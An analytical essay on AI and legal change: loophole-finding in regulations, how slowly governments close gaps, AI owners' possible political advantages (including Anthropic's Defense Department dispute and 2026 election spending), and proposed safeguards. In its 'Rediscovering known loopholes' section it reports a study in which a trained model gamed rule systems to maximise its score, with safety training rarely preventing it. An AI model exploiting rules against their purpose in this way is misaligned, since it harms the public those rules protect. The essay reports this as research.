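In *Legal exploits may emerge at scale*, Ringe and Folkerts (2026) report using language models to find a substantial number of vulnerabilities in German law that, to their knowledge, nobody had recorded before. Schneier (2026) quoted their work in November in *AIs Hacking the Law*. He had been predicting since 2021 that AI would find such loopholes.

German ministries issue regulations under powers that parliament has delegated by statute. Article 80 of the constitution requires each regulation to cite the statutory provisions that grant the power, and any part that the cited provisions don't cover is void. Ringe and Folkerts's examples include three regulations that seem to have this defect. One, from July 2026, made an advisory body's papers confidential. The government cited one subsection of the statute, but the power to organise that body is in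 the next subsection.

Language models are well suited to this kind of search, which requires comparing thousands of regulations with the provisions they cite. Most lawyers would find the work too tedious to attempt without a client, but a lawyer can check each result by reading a few short texts.

Ringe and Folkerts say only that the confidentiality rule may be void, and a court would have to settle the question. The government could argue that the subsection it left out refers back to the one it cited. But in 1999 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a regulation on cages for laying hens, partly because the ministry had not cited every provision it relied on. Ringe and Folkerts published only the vulnerabilities they believe would not cause serious harm if exploited, so outsiders can't check how many of the others are real.

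A missing citation has already changed how Germany punishes speeding. In April 2020 a new regulation introduced driving bans for less serious speeding offences. By July lawyers had noticed that it did not cite the provision authorising such bans, and the states went back to the old penalties. Adding the citation would have taken minutes, but the error gave opponents of the bans another chance to fight them. The transport minister now wanted milder penalties, some states disagreed, and the replacement took effect only in November 2021, with higher fines and without the stricter bans.

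Few gaps would do serious damage. *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes a stricter category, the "legal zero-day", that Sadler and Sherburn have proposed. The name comes from software flaws that developers have no time to fix. To qualify, a gap must be newly discovered, take effect before any court case, and come from outside the legal system (an executive order would not count). It must also cause significant harm to society and take a long time to fix. The confidentiality rule would probably fail the test of significant harm.

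### Rediscovering known loopholes

Inventing a strategy that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose is harder than finding a missing citation. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would invent such strategies without being told to look for loopholes. The researchers built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of which came from real regulations that people had exploited and authorities had later corrected, such as an American rule on share trading by company insiders. They removed the corrections to see whether the model would find the same loopholes again.

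The model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small one that anyone can download. It received the rules and a description of the scoring, and wrote plans for getting a high score. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into actions and calculated the outcome. Training then made the first model more likely to write high-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, so the model had to find another one.

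The trained model rediscovered 61 percent of the historical loopholes, and 91 percent of the strategies it found matched a real correction. An AI judge did the matching, but it agreed with human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Safety training did little to prevent models from finding loopholes. They refused openly harmful requests but rarely refused when asked only to get a high score.

The result is less striking because the same model, without the extra training, found 54 percent of the loopholes when it wrote an equal number of plans in one go. The model may also have known many of the loopholes already, because the researchers had collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. The other 40 rule systems were invented, which reduces this problem. About a third of the trained model's strategies for those systems matched no loophole that the researchers had planted.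 Some of these may be new loopholes, but the experiment did not test whether any strategy would convince a judge.

Liu and colleagues also found that each correction to the rules pushed the model towards subtler loopholes. Legislators could use the same kind of search to test a bill before passing it, but they would have to decide when to stop looking.

### Closing gaps takes longer than finding them

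Even before companies used AI to look for gaps in the law, they could exploit gaps faster than governments closed them. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip that exchanged data more slowly. The government didn't close the gap until October 2023.

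If people find gaps at a steady rate and the government eventually closes each one, a result from queueing theory called Little's law gives the average number open at any time:

open gaps = gaps found per month × months needed to close each one

Suppose taxpayers find two gaps in the tax law a month and the legislature takes 18 months to close each one. About 36 gaps are then open at any time. If AI helps taxpayers find 20 a month, and faster drafting lets the legislature close each one in 12 months, about 240 are open. If the legislature can close only ten a month, the number keeps growing.

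Faster drafting is of limited help in closing loopholes, because lawmakers must still agree to close them and the people who profit from them will lobby against it. For decades, American investment managers have paid the lower capital gains tax rate on much of their income, although several presidents have proposed ending the practice. Congress already knows about this loophole, so more legal analysis would not close it.

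### Purposive interpretation, anti-avoidance rules and retroactive correction

Courts can often close a gap in a law without waiting for the legislature. In purposive interpretation, a judge reads a rule in light of what it was meant to achieve. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory set up an American company that existed for six days, so that she could pay the lower tax due on a corporate reorganisation. She had followed the wording of the statute exactly, but the Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the transaction had no business purpose and was not what Congress meant by a reorganisation. Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts handle most exploits in this way.

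Purposive interpretation has limits. Gregory's case took more than six years, and courts are much more reluctant to stretch a criminal law beyond its wording. The method is also little help when a regulation is missing a required citation. The requirement exists to keep ministries within the powers parliament gave them, so a judge who considers that purpose has good reason to enforce it.

General anti-avoidance rules give tax authorities a similar power in advance. Britain's rule, from 2013, lets the authority cancel the tax advantage of an arrangement if no reasonable person could regard using it as reasonable. It covers schemes the legislature didn't foresee, but it creates uncertainty for taxpayers with unusual but honest arrangements. Officials also have to judge each scheme individually, which takes much longer if AI produces thousands of them. Since 2004 Britain has required the promoters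 of many schemes to disclose them, so the authority can learn of a gap in the law before it shows up in tax returns years later.

A legislature can also correct the law retroactively. In 1987, after a case about a partnership in Jersey, Parliament closed a gap that let British residents avoid income tax on profits from foreign partnerships. Advisers later sold a variation that used trusts on the Isle of Man. In 2008, Parliament closed that gap too and declared that the law had always had this meaning, so people who had used the scheme owed tax for past years. The Court of Appeal upheld the retroactive change in 2011.

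Retroactive correction takes away the reward for finding a gap quickly, but it deters people less if AI makes schemes cheaper. Suppose a scheme saves £100,000 in tax and costs £20,000 in advisers' fees. Ignoring interest and penalties, it is worth trying only if the chance of a retroactive correction is below 80 percent. If AI cuts the fee to £1,000, the scheme is worth trying whenever that chance is below 99 percent. A government would have to add penalties to restore the deterrent.

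European human rights law forbids retroactive criminal punishment. The German constitution generally prevents the legislature from changing the legal consequences of past events, although it may retroactively replace a void rule with a valid one. Money can also be easier to recover than goods. A tax authority can demand ten years of unpaid tax, but a government can't easily get back chips already running in another country.

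### Operating first and seeking permission later

In the summer of 2012, Lyft began arranging rides in San Francisco in drivers' own cars, without the permits California required for commercial passenger services. In November, the state's Public Utilities Commission issued Lyft a $20,000 citation. By the following January, the commission had agreed to let Lyft operate while it considered new rules. In September 2013, it created a legal category for such companies, with requirements for insurance, background checks and vehicle inspections. Lyft had changed the law in about fifteen months, while the American federal regulations in GAO's sample took four years on average.

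Tsebelis's theory helps explain why this can work. Veto players compare a proposal with the status quo, and a popular service changes the status quo. Officials who might have refused to allow Lyft in advance had to decide whether to take it away from people who already used it.

The strategy can fail when the people it harms are well organised. Uber introduced a similar service, UberPop, in Paris in 2014. France passed a law against it that October, and Uber suspended the service in July 2015 after violent protests by taxi drivers and the arrest of two of its managers.

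AI products can spread faster than taxi services because a company doesn't have to recruit drivers in each city. A company that designs the tests and safeguards for its products may shape legislators' views on how to regulate them. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety and privacy techniques for this purpose. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argued in 2003 that the makers of file-sharing software had designed it to reduce the burden of copyright law on themselves. A company can reduce a law's burden by avoiding the law or by getting a more favourable one.

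Companies can use encryption to avoid legal obligations. If a company can't read its users' messages, it can't hand them to the police and has less responsibility for moderating them. Synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones, may fall outside laws on consent and personal information. Federated learning trains a model across many devices without collecting the data in one place, which can make it harder for copyright owners to find out whose work a company used.

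Other techniques can influence future laws. Companies that release models openly may seek exemptions for open-source software. Companies that develop the tests for dangerous capabilities become the experts whom legislators consult. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote of a Californian bill in 2024 that the immaturity of AI testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had urged the US government in 2023 to help such tests mature. Yew and Judge think arguments like these direct regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

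They treat whether the techniques protect people as a separate question, which makes their argument easier to defend but less useful to a regulator. If synthetic records can't be traced to any patient, a hospital that uses them has removed the risk that privacy law exists to prevent, and it hardly matters that it also saved money. But if the records reveal details of real patients, the hospital has escaped the law while the risk remains. To find out which is true, a regulator needs technical staff who don't depend on the company.

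The companies' argument about testing could also have been right even though it suited them, because AI testing really was immature in 2023 and 2024. Yew and Judge's explanation would become much more convincing if, even as the tests improved, a company kept calling them too immature for binding rules while relying on them to justify its own releases.

### Hartzog and Silbey on expertise and habit

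Lyft and the users of tax schemes wanted the law to have a different effect. The law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue in their essay *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI can ruin institutions without anyone intending it. They are concerned with the rule of law, universities and a free press. Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. Such institutions work and adapt because people with recognised roles cooperate, challenge one another and answer openly for their decisions.
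2. AI systems erode those people's expertise.
3. AI systems cut short the process by which people reach decisions.
4. AI systems isolate people from one another.
5. These effects come from how current AI systems are built, so they occur even when people use the systems as intended.

Hartzog and Silbey conclude that current AI systems are likely to destroy these institutions, and call the systems a "death sentence" for them. If they are right, a statute could still require an agency to give reasons for its decisions even though nobody there could tell a good reason from a bad one.

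The first premise describes institutions at their best. A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority challenged its treatment of parents, and her superiors ignored her. This example doesn't refute the premise, but a fair comparison would be between AI and institutions as they are, including those that already ignore their experts.

The premise about expertise has some support from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. After the introduction, doctors working without the AI found growths of the relevant type in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was not randomized, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. A clinic that always uses the AI might still find more growths overall. But agencies and courts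 need people to catch the software's mistakes, which is hard for someone who can no longer do the work alone.

Shortening a procedure can do harm because its slow parts often reveal problems. An official who has to write the reasons for a rule may discover that they don't support it. If software writes the reasons, she may never find out. However, some procedures take months and reveal nothing. An official who asks a model for the strongest objections to her draft may also think harder than she would have alone.

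The claim about isolation has the least evidence. A junior lawyer who takes every question to a chatbot may not learn that her colleagues share her doubts about an order. But AI can also show officials views they would otherwise miss. Britain's Consult tool, for example, sorted 50,000 responses that few officials would have read in full.

Most of the disagreement is about the final premise. Managers decide much of how an office uses AI. American housing staff had to give written reasons for disagreeing with DOGE's software, but people made that rule, and the staff's managers could have required written reasons for agreeing instead. An office could also make junior lawyers write their own analysis before they see the model's. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that managers short of money will rarely choose the slower method, which is plausible. But the damage would then come partly from tight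 budgets, and an office with enough money and a reason to keep its experts could avoid it.

The loss of expertise would also be slow and hard to notice. Suppose a government legal office gives all its junior work to AI, stops hiring trainees, and loses 4 percent of its experienced lawyers each year. After five years it still has 82 percent of them, and its costs have fallen. After twenty years it has 44 percent. If other offices have done the same, it can't hire experienced replacements, and new trainees would need, say, fifteen years to become as experienced as the lawyers it lost.

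## Whether owners of capable AI gain a special advantage

A government legal office that has lost its experienced lawyers depends on whoever supplies its AI. The supplier has its own interests in tax, copyright, energy and AI law, and it decides who may use its best system. Faster institutional change would concentrate power if AI owners could get more out of AI than other users. They might do so in five ways, some of which are open to any rich company.

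| Possible advantage | Particular to AI owners? |
|---|---|
| Earlier access to better models | Yes, until they release the model |
| More computing power | Partly, since others can rent it |
| Control over what other people's models will do | Yes |
| Knowledge of what is coming | Mostly, though government testers share some of it |
| Money | No |

### Earlier access to better models

An AI company has a new model before its customers do. During that time, its lobbyists could use the model to search a draft budget for places to insert a profitable clause, while opponents were still using weaker software. A capability lead is the length of time an owner has a system that rivals cannot match.

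But AI companies earn money by selling access, so a rival lobbyist can normally rent a new model on the day it comes out. If one company refuses to sell, another usually has a model that is nearly as capable. Epoch AI, a research group, rates models on an index that combines many tests of ability. Between February and April 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model that scored between 155 and 157, and the differences between the scores were smaller than the uncertainty in each one. The best open-weight model at the end of April, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152.

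Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it, and its maker can't take it back. So the lag between these models and the best closed ones roughly measures how long the owners of the closed models could keep an ability from everyone else, even if they all refused to sell access.

Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months between January and late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model had not been significantly better. The test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of simulated rescorings. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the estimate to six months.

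Other measurements suggest a longer lead. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open models six to seven months behind on cyber tasks in October 2026. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't practise on, and finds that the gap is nearly twice as large on the private ones. That would turn a four-month lead into one of nearly eight. Part of the difference may be an error, because some private testers reach open models through outside hosting firms that may run them badly. But the lead could also be longer than Epoch AI's index shows, because owners don't always release their most capable models and the index leaves those out.

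None of these tests measures political influence. In the British persuasion experiments, a model's training affected its persuasiveness more than its size did, so a model four months behind the leader in general ability could match it at persuading voters, or be much further behind.

### How much fits inside a four-month lead

Suppose an owner keeps a new model to itself, and everyone else gets an equally good one four months later. A 60-day comment period could open and close with two months of the lead left. Two White House reviews of average length, about 50 days each, could also fit back to back. Lyft's change to California's transport rules took about fifteen months, too long to fit even an eight-month lead. An average regulation in GAO's sample took four years, so the owner's opponents would have an equally good model for 44 of those 48 months.

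However, long procedures include some short steps. A bill may spend two years in a legislature and still change in one afternoon, when a committee votes on an amendment that most members have not read. An owner that used its new model that afternoon would need a lead of only a few days.

The owner will also keep improving its models. By the time opponents catch up with its January model, it may have a better one, so they could remain four months behind for years. Whether this matters depends on the task. An opponent who finds a missing citation in a regulation four months later often still has time to act. But if the task is to hide a clause from the other side's software, the better model may win every time, and a four-month lead that never closes could give its owner a permanent advantage. The early experiment with a lobbyist and a critic did not measure how large a lead this would require.

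An early gain can also outlast the lead that produced it. Suppose a clause that favours a company becomes law two months before opponents get software that can detect it. Repealing the clause requires the consent of both chambers and usually the president, while the company needs only one of them to refuse. A lead of a few months could therefore produce a rule that lasts for decades, if nobody notices it in time. The danger is much greater with small clauses than with widely debated ones, which people can notice without software.

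### Computing power

Two organisations with the same model can differ in how many copies they run. An owner with its own data centres could use ten thousand copies to work on state tax codes, and if chips were scarce, it could give its own work priority over its customers'.

An owner's greater access to computing would not help much with most political work, because that work needs so little of it. If a chatbot conversation as long as those in the canvassing experiment costs 5 pence, a million of them cost £50,000, which a trade union could afford. The union would run out of willing listeners long before it ran out of money, as the group that texted 1.1 million people in Wisconsin did.

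Computing power would matter more if the company had to search through millions of possible amendments and test each against a model of the economy, or if the best answers needed days of processing. Even then, the company would have to take its results to the same few senators as everyone else. I therefore rank computing power as the weakest advantage particular to AI owners, although I base this on costs rather than on any observed contest.

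### Control over other people's models

The owner of an AI model can forbid customers to use it for some purpose, train it to refuse, or let it do the job badly, while keeping an unrestricted version for itself. If a tenants' group's chatbot stopped drafting objections in the last week of a comment period, the group would have little time to find another.

Customers who notice a restriction can switch to a competitor or an open model, so this kind of control works best where switching is slow or the restriction is hard to see. The clearest real case is Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), a customer with far more power than a tenants' group.

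The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either.

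On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it.

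Anthropic's terms had in effect made it a veto player over two uses of its model. A government can drop a supplier more easily than it can abolish an upper house, and the department dropped Anthropic. But it didn't treat Claude as easy to replace. After the ban, it kept negotiating for a contract and told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close", and the government later discussed working with the company on a newer model, Mythos. A very good model evidently gives its owner some bargaining power over a government, but Anthropic did not have enough to keep both its terms and the department's business.

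The courts disagreed about how much control the company had. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see what the department did with Claude. A federal appeals court in Washington, which heard a parallel case, stressed instead that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court's view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

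Both descriptions can be accurate, since a company can shape a model before delivery and still have no way to change it afterwards. Most customers have less protection than the Pentagon had, because they use the model on servers that the owner or its partners run, where the owner can change what it will do at any time.

### Did a frontier model speed up the lawsuit?

If owning a frontier model lets a company get through the courts faster than others, Anthropic's lawsuit should show some sign of it. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the company sued in California on 9 March, ten days after the ban. It filed the complaint with a request for emergency relief, six sworn declarations and 27 exhibits. Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that protects a party while the case continues, on 26 March, seventeen days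 after the filing. Anthropic won final judgment on 27 August.

The company waited 181 days from the ban to the final judgment, and the court had the case for all but the first ten. If Claude had prepared the complaint instantly, the total would have fallen by less than 6 percent. Lawyers on both sides also had briefs to write in June, but they followed a schedule the court had set in April. The judge then held a hearing in late July and took another month to decide.

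Seventeen days is quick for a federal court, but emergency relief is open to anyone who can show an urgent need for it, and the law firm Perkins Coie, which had no frontier model, won it faster the year before. In March 2025 Trump issued an executive order to punish the firm for its past clients and cases. The firm sued on 11 March, won a temporary order the next day, and got its final judgment on 2 May, after 52 days. The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because Perkins Coie's raised no questions about military software. Even so, good lawyers and an urgent claim are enough to explain Anthropic's speed.

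The injunction came quickly, but its effect was also limited. Lin (2026) wrote in the order that it restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, and that it neither required the department to use Claude nor stopped it from switching to other suppliers. She delayed the injunction for a week so that the government could appeal, which it did.

The department had also declared Anthropic a risk under a second statute, and only the Washington court could review that declaration. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the company lost there by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute in the California case covers an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it, and the majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that this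 reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces contract terms the government dislikes. In early March, the department had ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended about three weeks before the ruling.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The dispute had by then lasted almost nine months, more than twice Epoch AI's four-month lag.

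The government moved much faster than the company because it already had the formal power to act. Trump announced the ban on social media before Hegseth's deadline expired. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials finished after taking two of the three steps it was supposed to justify. This haste contributed to the government's loss in California, where Lin found its decision arbitrary, but it did not prevent the win in Washington.

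Money probably helped Anthropic most. The Washington judges noted reports that its valuation had risen above $900 billion since the ban. A small supplier that lost its federal customers for nine months might have had to accept the department's terms, even with a strong legal case and good software.

### Knowledge of what is coming

AI companies know what their next models can do before legislators do. A company that expects its next system to be very good at breaking into computers can prepare the rule it wants, brief friendly officials, and choose when everyone else finds out.

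Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, though not obviously to the owner's benefit. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised concern about how quickly attackers might exploit software flaws. By early May the administration was reportedly considering whether to require companies to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models. The president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, compared the idea to the FDA's review of medicines. Knowing about the model early let Anthropic choose when to reveal it, but did not let the company determine how officials would respond.

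The owners' head start has also shrunk, because a federal testing centre has begun signing voluntary agreements with developers to examine models for national security risks. Officials who test a model before its release learn some of what the company knows, but they see only what the company agrees to show them.

Understanding AI also does not guarantee an understanding of voters. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched an election fund, Leading the Future, to support light regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports, citing an analysis by The Intercept, that the fund and its main rival put $50.7 million into the 2026 primaries, but that by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The industry pulled back once it became clear how much the public disliked data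 centres and AI itself, which people who had seen the next models early had apparently not foreseen.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

Political donations work the same way whether they come from software, oil or gambling companies. They buy the kind of informal power that Acemoglu and Robinson's landowners bought, and AI companies have a great deal of money to spend.

AI companies, executives and investors have funded different sides in the 2026 election. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future had $125 million from donors including Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

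According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it supported won, with two races still too close to call. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

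The two groups' most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, had written New York's AI safety law as a state legislator. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost, so spending alone didn't decide the race. Attacks may work better than support, or voters may have had reasons unrelated to AI.

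Leading the Future also had expensive failures. It spent more than $4.1 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost a Senate race in South Carolina, a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governor's race and then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. After the Bores race, so many OpenAI employees objected that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million. AI companies still depend on scarce researchers who can leave, which gives those researchers some informal power over the owners' political behaviour. Automating the research would presumably weaken that power.

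Other rich donors spent far more. The cryptocurrency industry's fund spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company, but he was rich before he founded it. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of his money went to Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

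None of this spending required a frontier model. Scripps News lists television advertisements, text messages and mailers, which campaigns could buy long before ChatGPT. NDTV Profit's account of the two groups includes no case of a company using its own AI systems to choose races, write advertisements or talk to voters. Staff at AI companies very probably use their own models for memos and research, just as lobbyists elsewhere use AI. That would be a special advantage only if their model was better than their opponents' and the difference changed a result. The public record of these elections contains no evidence of either.

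### The campaign to override state AI laws

Above all, many technology companies have wanted Congress to pass a law that overrides state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove that provision (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands*, 2026).

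Supporters tried again in November 2025, when Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language. They failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened some of their federal broadband money. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe objections from both parties, including from the Republican governor of Florida, in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) points out a basic weakness of such an order, which is that only Congress, not the president, can override a state law.

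In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. By November, Trahan was proposing to override only weaker state laws and let stricter ones stand, nearly the opposite of what the industry had first asked for. At the end of that month, none of the past year's main attempts to override state laws had been enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

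Nearly seventeen months had passed since the Senate vote, long enough for four consecutive four-month leads. The supporters lacked votes, and owning the best models did not get them any. Drafting cannot have been the obstacle, because Congress and the White House produced one text after another.

The companies are in a much stronger position when they want to stop a federal law. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A group that wants no federal rules therefore needs only 41 senators to block them. Overriding state laws requires a federal statute, which needs the same 60 votes as well as support from the House and the president.

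The industry did better in Colorado, where Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act of 2024. Before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a weaker law based on notifying people, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed, since defending a law costs money and the state could have lost, but a company doesn't need a frontier model to file one. Colorado had also postponed the act in 2025, so some legislators already had doubts about it.

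Two Californian bills from 2025 would have affected AI owners less directly. SB 813 would have had the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and its original version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither became law that year. If a law like SB 813 did pass, certifiers would need tests, and AI companies know best how to design them. An AI company that wrote the test it had to pass would have an advantage that an oil company could not buy, even if it were equally rich.

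On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Because the accord is voluntary and changes no law, it needed no committee, comment period or Senate vote. A company that stopped complying would break a public promise, but no court could make it comply.

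## Safeguards and what each would slow down

A binding safeguard has to pass through the same legislatures as any other law, and many proposed safeguards work by deliberately slowing something down. The important questions about each one are therefore which kind of delay it changes, whom it slows, what drawbacks it has, and whether anyone has tried it.

| Safeguard | Delay it changes | Whom it mainly slows | Main cost | Tried? |
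|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on comments | Adds a little work | Mass campaigns | Less privacy, fewer genuine comments | Agencies are considering them |
| Weighing arguments, not counting messages | Cuts work | Mass campaigns | Officials learn less about how many people care | Yes, in US federal agencies |
| Testing bills for loopholes | Adds work before the vote | The bill's sponsors | False alarms, and a list of gaps that could leak | In part |
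| Legislative approval of government AI | Adds agreement time | The executive and its suppliers | Useful systems wait | Not for AI |
| Triggers set in advance | Moves agreement earlier | Those who gain while no rule applies | A bad measure sets off the wrong rule | Yes, for simple measures |
| Expiry dates | Adds agreement time later | Those who want to keep the rule | Repeated renewals | Yes |
| Access to capable models | Cuts work | Nobody directly | Dependence on a supplier | In part |
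| Disclosure of AI use in lobbying | Adds a little work | Lobbyists | Paperwork that may reveal little | For lobbying in general |

### Checking senders and weighing arguments

US federal agencies are already supposed to weigh arguments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) notes in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) that the Administrative Procedure Act lets the public submit "data, views, or arguments". Agencies must consider the relevant material they receive, but ten thousand copies of an objection contain no argument that isn't in the first. ACUS recommends software that removes duplicates, and wants campaigns to send one comment with many signatures.

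An elected board has a legitimate interest in how many people support or oppose a rule, because its members answer to voters. But the people who submit comments are rarely a fair sample of the public. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would measure local opinion to within about three percentage points, and a board could run it during the comment period without adding delay. The survey would cost money, and many respondents would know little about the rule.

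An agency can check that a human is sending a comment, or it can make the sender prove who they are. The first check stops automatic submissions, but not an employee who pastes in a thousand invented letters. Proof of identity would prevent more forgery, but someone commenting on a rule that affects their employer may have good reason to stay anonymous. Planning Magazine reports two compromises. An agency can ask only for a ZIP code, or it can confirm who people are and then let them comment anonymously.

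Congress has twice considered making checks mandatory. The Comment Integrity and Management Act would require agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment, according to the Congressional Record (2024). Government Executive (2024) reported that the House passed it without opposition in May 2024, but it did not become law. A House committee approved a new version in July 2026 by 24 votes to 19, according to LegiScan's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

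### California's law applied to one regulation

California acted faster. State senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced SB 1159 in February 2026, and the governor signed it less than eight months later, on 30 September. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no vote against it in the final floor votes of either chamber, so a legislature can evidently respond to AI this quickly when none of its members objects.

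*SB 1159* (2026), a law reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy, excludes AI systems from the "persons" who may comment, request records or speak at meetings under seven state laws. It also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person took part. People may still use AI for their own participation if its "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with what an ordinary person would do. The law should take effect in January 2027, so it hasn't been tested yet.

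Suppose the Southern California air district votes again on its gas-appliance rules in 2027 and receives another 20,000 emails. Staff would first need to find out whether AI sent any of them. The law lets them use detection tools that large AI developers must provide. But according to *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote for legislators, those tools check audio, images and video, so they would not help with emails.

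Staff could contact the supposed senders instead, but only about 3 percent of those the district contacted in 2025 replied. At that rate, the district would have to contact nearly 14,000 people to get 400 replies, roughly the number needed to estimate the share of false messages to within five percentage points. Even then, the people who replied might not be typical. Checking senders as they submit is easier, and the Bay Area's air district may replace email with a web form, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026).

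If the checks reveal that a firm invented the senders and used AI, the firm broke the new law, although the section containing the ban sets no penalty. The ban does not apply if the firm used a template and a mailing list, though other laws against fraud might. CiviClick, whose platform a consultant used for the 2025 campaign, denies that the campaign involved AI and says it supports SB 1159. If all 20,000 senders are real, the board faces the same pressure as before.

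The law could also slow people it was not aimed at, such as a reporter who might use AI to send the same records request to several hundred cities, which is more than an ordinary person would do. The First Amendment Coalition and Oakland Privacy, which opposed the bill, warned that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding what counts as AI. The problem supporters want to solve is real, since the vice mayor of Vacaville says AI-generated records requests are slowing the city's answers to other residents. But agencies could already ask people to narrow an excessive request.

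### AI representatives for citizens

The limit on volume also conflicts with a proposal for involving more people in government. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) suggests that AI agents that know their users' preferences could take part in local government proceedings on their behalf, and later in state and federal ones. Few people have time to follow a zoning board, even when its decisions affect their homes. If agents did that work, Caputo argues, laws could reflect people's wishes more closely than they do when representatives guess at them between elections.

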